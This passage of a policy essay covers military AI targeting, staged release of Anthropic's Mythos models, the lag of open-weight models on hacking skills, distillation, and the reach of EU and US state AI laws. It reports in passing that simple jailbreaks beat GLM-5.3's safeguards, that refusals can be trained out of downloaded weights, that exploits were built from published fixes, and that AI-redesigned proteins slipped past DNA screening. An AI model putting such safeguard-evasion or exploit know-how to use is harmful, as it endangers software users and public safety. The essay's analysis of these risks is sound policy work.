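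Some evidence suggests that reviewers do hurry. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources said some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, although they knew about 10% of the names were wrong. They also said the number of names depended on how broadly the military defined a militant, so the definition acted like a threshold. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for analysts. The report relies on anonymous sources, but the danger it describes is very similar to the one in the launcher example.

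Training can reduce over-reliance on AI, though a little may not be enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public making choices in a survey, so trained analysts might do better, but analysts in a war have far more to review and less time.

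The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts need to know when to question a recommendation. They need information from outside the system that made the recommendation to do this. A reviewer who checks a target against the database that produced it will usually agree with it, however careful they are. Requiring a recent image of a building before approving a strike on it would be a stronger check, and might have saved the school in Minab. It would also slow strikes, and some targets would escape.

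### Which rules apply

The laws of war apply whatever software an army uses, and an AI recommendation does not relieve commanders of their duties. They must distinguish civilians from military targets, take feasible precautions to verify what they are attacking, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. EconoTimes reports that the UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike in Minab was a war crime.

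Rules written for civilian AI mostly do not cover military use. The EU's AI Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company makes them. A company that sells a system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act, but the Act does not restrict what an army does with the system. If a police force or hospital later uses an army's system, the Act applies to that new use. Whether the Act covers a model can therefore depend on the model's purpose, which is often easier to change than anything else about it.

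The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For some kinds of autonomous weapon, senior officials must approve the project before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, and the department can revise it without asking Congress.

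Hegseth's order on "any lawful use" removes limits that developers set but leaves the directive and the laws of war in place. The remaining protection therefore depends on what those rules cover. The directive covers weapons, so it mostly leaves out software that recommends targets to a person, as Maven reportedly did in Iran. Neither the directive nor the AI Act sets a confidence threshold, a minimum time for reviewing a target or a maximum age for a satellite image. The armed forces set these themselves, often in procedures the public cannot read.

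## Whether monitoring and law reach copies and derivatives

Meta could forbid foreign armies to use Llama, but it could not see how Chinese researchers used their copy or take it back. Civilian regulators face the same difficulty with anything that has left a developer's computers. Developers and regulators can see and stop different things depending on whether a customer uses a model through the company's interface, downloads it, makes a derivative from it, or runs a finished program that needs no model.

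### Behind the company's interface

The developer of a closed model can screen requests and close accounts. It can also repair a safeguard for everyone at once or withdraw the model. In 2026 Anthropic suspended all access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and later restored it.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also show how much a developer can vary control without changing the weights. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 users get a message when a less powerful model answers instead, and that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days to help it deal with malicious activity.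 This retention gives customers who want nobody to keep their data a good reason to prefer a model they can run themselves.

### What Anthropic's delay bought

Anthropic reached this arrangement through staged release, which means giving a model to a few users first and more people later. On 7 April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations under its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic expected similar hacking abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to use them first.

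Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows how far repairs fell behind. It gives figures up to 22 May for the company's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had checked it | 1,752 |
| The check found a real flaw | 1,587 |
| The check confirmed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |

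By then Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and they had repaired 75 of them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. The count was early, since developers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and it missed some repairs that maintainers didn't announce. But Anthropic accepted that the count was also low because the volunteers who maintain much of this software were already overloaded.

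The delay helped organisations most when they had their own paid engineers to act on the findings. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Companies also used Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the details, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would put users at risk. Outside firms had also checked many of the reports. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and he may be largely right about that.

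Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working way to attack it. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline and 262% more in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, and raised four false alarms.

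The restriction probably mattered most because it kept attackers from using a model that was much better at building exploits. Much of the success in finding vulnerabilities may have come from the money and publicity, which Anthropic could have provided without the restriction.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners and said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. Anthropic released Fable 5, with safeguards, seven days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had judged all existing safeguards insufficient less than three months earlier. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but outsiders had no agreed standard for judging whether they were now good enough.

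On 2 June Anthropic also expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. One arrived sooner, when the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 by the middle of September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, describe the model as similarly good at building exploits. They found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The delay had given defenders about five months.

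### Downloaded models and the lag

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that once a developer releases a model's weights, the developer's power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model is "lost permanently". Refusals also offer little protection, because people who have the weights can often train the model not to refuse. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the hazardous tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

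This loss of control also makes open weights useful. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and know that no supplier will change or retire it. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. A ban on releasing them would therefore have drawbacks even for people who worry about misuse.

How long safeguards on closed models protect people depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a closed model on public sale first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. A version of Claude had reached that level 93 days earlier. Barry uses a separate Epoch AI index to compare hacking skills alone in *Open-weight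 models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May | Best models since January | 4 months on average |
| Hacking skills (AISI) | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Hacking skills (Barry) | October | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
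| General ability (Raschka) | December | Amazon Ergo, the leading American one | 177 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights appeared on 4 November. Defenders should plan around that shorter figure, because it measures how long they had before the ability was free to download. Raschka starts counting when a closed model goes on public sale, so a company that first shares a model with selected defenders gives them time beyond the measured lag.

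Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability in January and open-weight models follow six months later. An organisation that starts replacing its vulnerable software in January and needs nine months (an invented figure) is exposed from July to October. Only faster repairs or a longer lag could shorten that exposure; better safeguards on the closed model could not.

A published security fix can alert attackers to the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. Developers of open-source software may therefore have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

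Downloadable models can also become more dangerous even if they stay equally far behind the best closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the gap in hacking skills has broadly held since July. But the models people can now download are roughly as good at hacking as the best closed models were in June, after one of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest test.

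*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was premature when it argued in June that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate about restricting Mythos pointless. The US standards agency NIST later tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 41 difficult exploit-building tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, full control over what the target runs, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average. By December, however, restricting a model at the level of Mythos 5 would have done much less to keep that ability from attackers.

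### Derivatives and distillation

A derivative is harder to track than an exact copy, because licences tend to loosen and documentation tends to shrink as people pass models on. A website that hosts models can remove one, but copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

Distillation poses a different problem because it does not require the teacher model's weights. Training a student model on a closed model's answers can copy some of the closed model's abilities into a model that its developer does not control and that may lack the same safeguards. The teacher's developer can see requests as they come through its interface and block suspicious-looking accounts. Afterward, its only evidence of copying may be a resemblance between the two models.

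The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of using Fable's best outputs to train Kimi K3. The article offers only indirect support for this allegation. Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on hacking, which would make sense if it had learned mostly from Claude's answers on other subjects. If so, Fable's safeguards also limited what Kimi K3 could learn about hacking, because it could not train on answers that Fable refused to give. Any such benefit was brief, since Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 on AISI's new tests within months.

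IFP wants Congress, the Justice Department and three other federal agencies to help companies counter distillation by rivals. They would have to distinguish this copying from ordinary use. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and a small firm may save a model's answers to train a program that sorts its email. A rule against all training on model outputs would prohibit both practices, and a foreign developer who denied distilling anything would still be hard to punish.

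### Programs and other products

A finished program, like the sales page that GPT-5.3-Codex made, is out of the model developer's reach. But an inspector can test it or read its code, and its owner can repair it or switch it off.

Physical products may have to pass through a company that can check them, such as DNA made to order, which suppliers screen for dangerous sequences. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested this screening in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025). They used AI design software to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and submitted the corresponding sequences to four screening programs. They worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

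Because the programs looked for similarity to known sequences, they missed many of the redesigned versions. Wittmann and colleagues warned the programs' makers, who helped develop fixes and put them into use. Afterwards the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work like the originals. Since they still miss about 3% of these, suppliers also need to know who their customers are and what each order is for.

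This repair went much better than the repair of open-source software under Glasswing. A few screening programs check orders for many suppliers, so improving them strengthened a large part of the system. It also required no change to the AI design tools, which were open-source and could not be recalled. However, American law did not require every supplier to screen its orders when the study appeared. The researchers also practised a kind of staged release by letting an independent biosecurity organisation decide who may see the sensitive details.

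### Who is responsible under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. If training used more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Its provider must also test it, reduce those risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open.

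Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a test based on computation:

computation used for the modification > 1/3 × computation used to train the original model

If the modifier cannot find out how much computation the original model took, the guidelines use a fixed figure of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. A modifier who meets the test for an ordinary model has to document only the changes and the new training data, but one who meets it for a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties for such models.

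Few modifiers will use enough computation to meet the test. If a developer trained a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, using about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, someone else would have to run all those chips for more than 33 days to become the provider of a modified version. Running 100 of them for one day would use a ten-thousandth of the original computation, which may be enough to change how a model responds to harmful requests. Because the test measures only the size of a change, it can miss small changes that are dangerous. It does spare universities and small firms from the duties of a frontier developer each time they adapt a model.

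A student model trained from scratch on a teacher model's answers is a new model rather than a modification, so its developer's duties depend on the student's own training computation. Efficient training could leave the student below the threshold for systemic risk, even if its abilities were close to those of a teacher above the threshold.

The guidelines also cover models whose developers clearly exclude the EU market. If another company builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, that company counts as the model's provider, so the regulator at least has someone it can hold responsible.

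The duties of model providers have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act does not cover systems exclusively for military use.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, counting those used for any later changes they make to it. The 100-day run above would fall below this threshold, although the EU would presume that the resulting model poses systemic risk. A covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. It must report critical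 safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires these large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration and that the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 is broadly similar and takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could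 show whether anyone outside the company agrees that its safeguards are good enough, which Fable 5's release left open.

These laws add useful scrutiny of the original developers, but they mostly do not apply to someone who downloads a frontier model and changes it slightly, because that person uses far too little computation to be covered. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the Act much closer to California's law. A rule about distilled models would fill a gap, but a regulator could apply it only after showing where the distilled model's training data came from.

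| Stage | Who can see the use | Who can stop it | Duties under these AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behind an interface | Developer | Developer | The largest developers have most of them |
| Downloaded model | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | The original developer keeps its duties but has lost control |
| Slightly modified derivative | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Usually none for the modifier |
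| Student model | Its developer, until it releases the weights | Its developer, until it releases the weights | They depend on the student's own size and its developer's revenue |
| Finished program | Its owner, and inspectors with access | Its owner, or a court | Usually none because AI wrote it |

Monitoring and law offer the least protection against slightly modified derivatives. The maker of such a derivative usually has no duties as a model provider, and the original developer cannot monitor it. Someone who uses it to break into a hospital's computers still commits a crime, but the police have to find that person before they can be prosecuted. General criminal law also does little to make anyone check the derivative beforehand.

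Finished programs are better covered than the table suggests, because other laws apply regardless of who or what wrote them. Since September 2026, for example, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and from December 2027 the companies must also meet wider security requirements. These duties are the same whether Claude or the company's staff wrote the program. The rules generally do not cover programs that a firm writes only for its own use, which coding agents make much easier to produce.

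### Incident reports, origin records and agent identifiers

Incident reporting works best when whoever must report can see what happened. If an attacker used a model through the developer's own interface, the developer can search its logs. If the attacker used a downloaded derivative, the developer may learn of the attack from the news, and a reporting deadline won't help it find out sooner. California partly addresses this by also letting members of the public report critical safety incidents. But a hospital that is attacked may not know which model the attackers used, or whether they used one.

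SB 53 also defines critical incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, and by then the thief may have made many copies. The federal reporting law that IFP recommends could give every large American developer the same duties. To help with copies, the law would have to cover thefts before they cause injury and let investigators share what they learn with anyone running a related model.

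Records of a model's origin help more with tracing models and correcting faults. A developer can sign a model's files cryptographically, so that anyone can check who published them and whether they have changed. Altering a single weight invalidates the signature, so it identifies exact copies very reliably but cannot show what an altered copy came from. Somebody has to record which model each derivative was made from, as many people on Hugging Face already do, so that anyone who finds a fault can warn the makers of derivatives.

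People who want to hide a model's origin will leave the record blank. Investigators can sometimes still recognise a derivative because most of its weights remain close to its parent's, but this would not work for a model trained to imitate the parent from different starting weights. Origin records are therefore a good way to get repairs to people who want them, but they won't reliably catch anyone hiding a model's origin. A note in a program's history identifying the coding agent that wrote it has the same weakness, because the programmer can delete the note.

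A website often cannot tell whose agent it is dealing with. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, its own identifier, much as each aircraft has its own registration. Anyone dealing with the agent could look up information about it, such as whether it meets certain safety standards. After an accident, an investigator would know whom to contact, and a website could block an agent that had repeatedly caused trouble.

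An agent on a downloaded model could run without an identifier, and an agent breaking into a company would be very unlikely to show one. Identifiers therefore work only if others refuse to deal with agents that lack them. A bank can refuse before it moves money, because the agent needs its cooperation. Hugging Face could not have protected itself this way from agents that exploited a flaw to get in. Strict requirements would also reduce privacy somewhat, since a person's identifiers could link everything their agents do.

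An identifier also covers only the agent, not what it makes. A program can stay in use for years after the session in which an agent wrote it, so its owner would have to keep a separate record of which agent and model produced it. None of the three state laws requires the owner to keep one.
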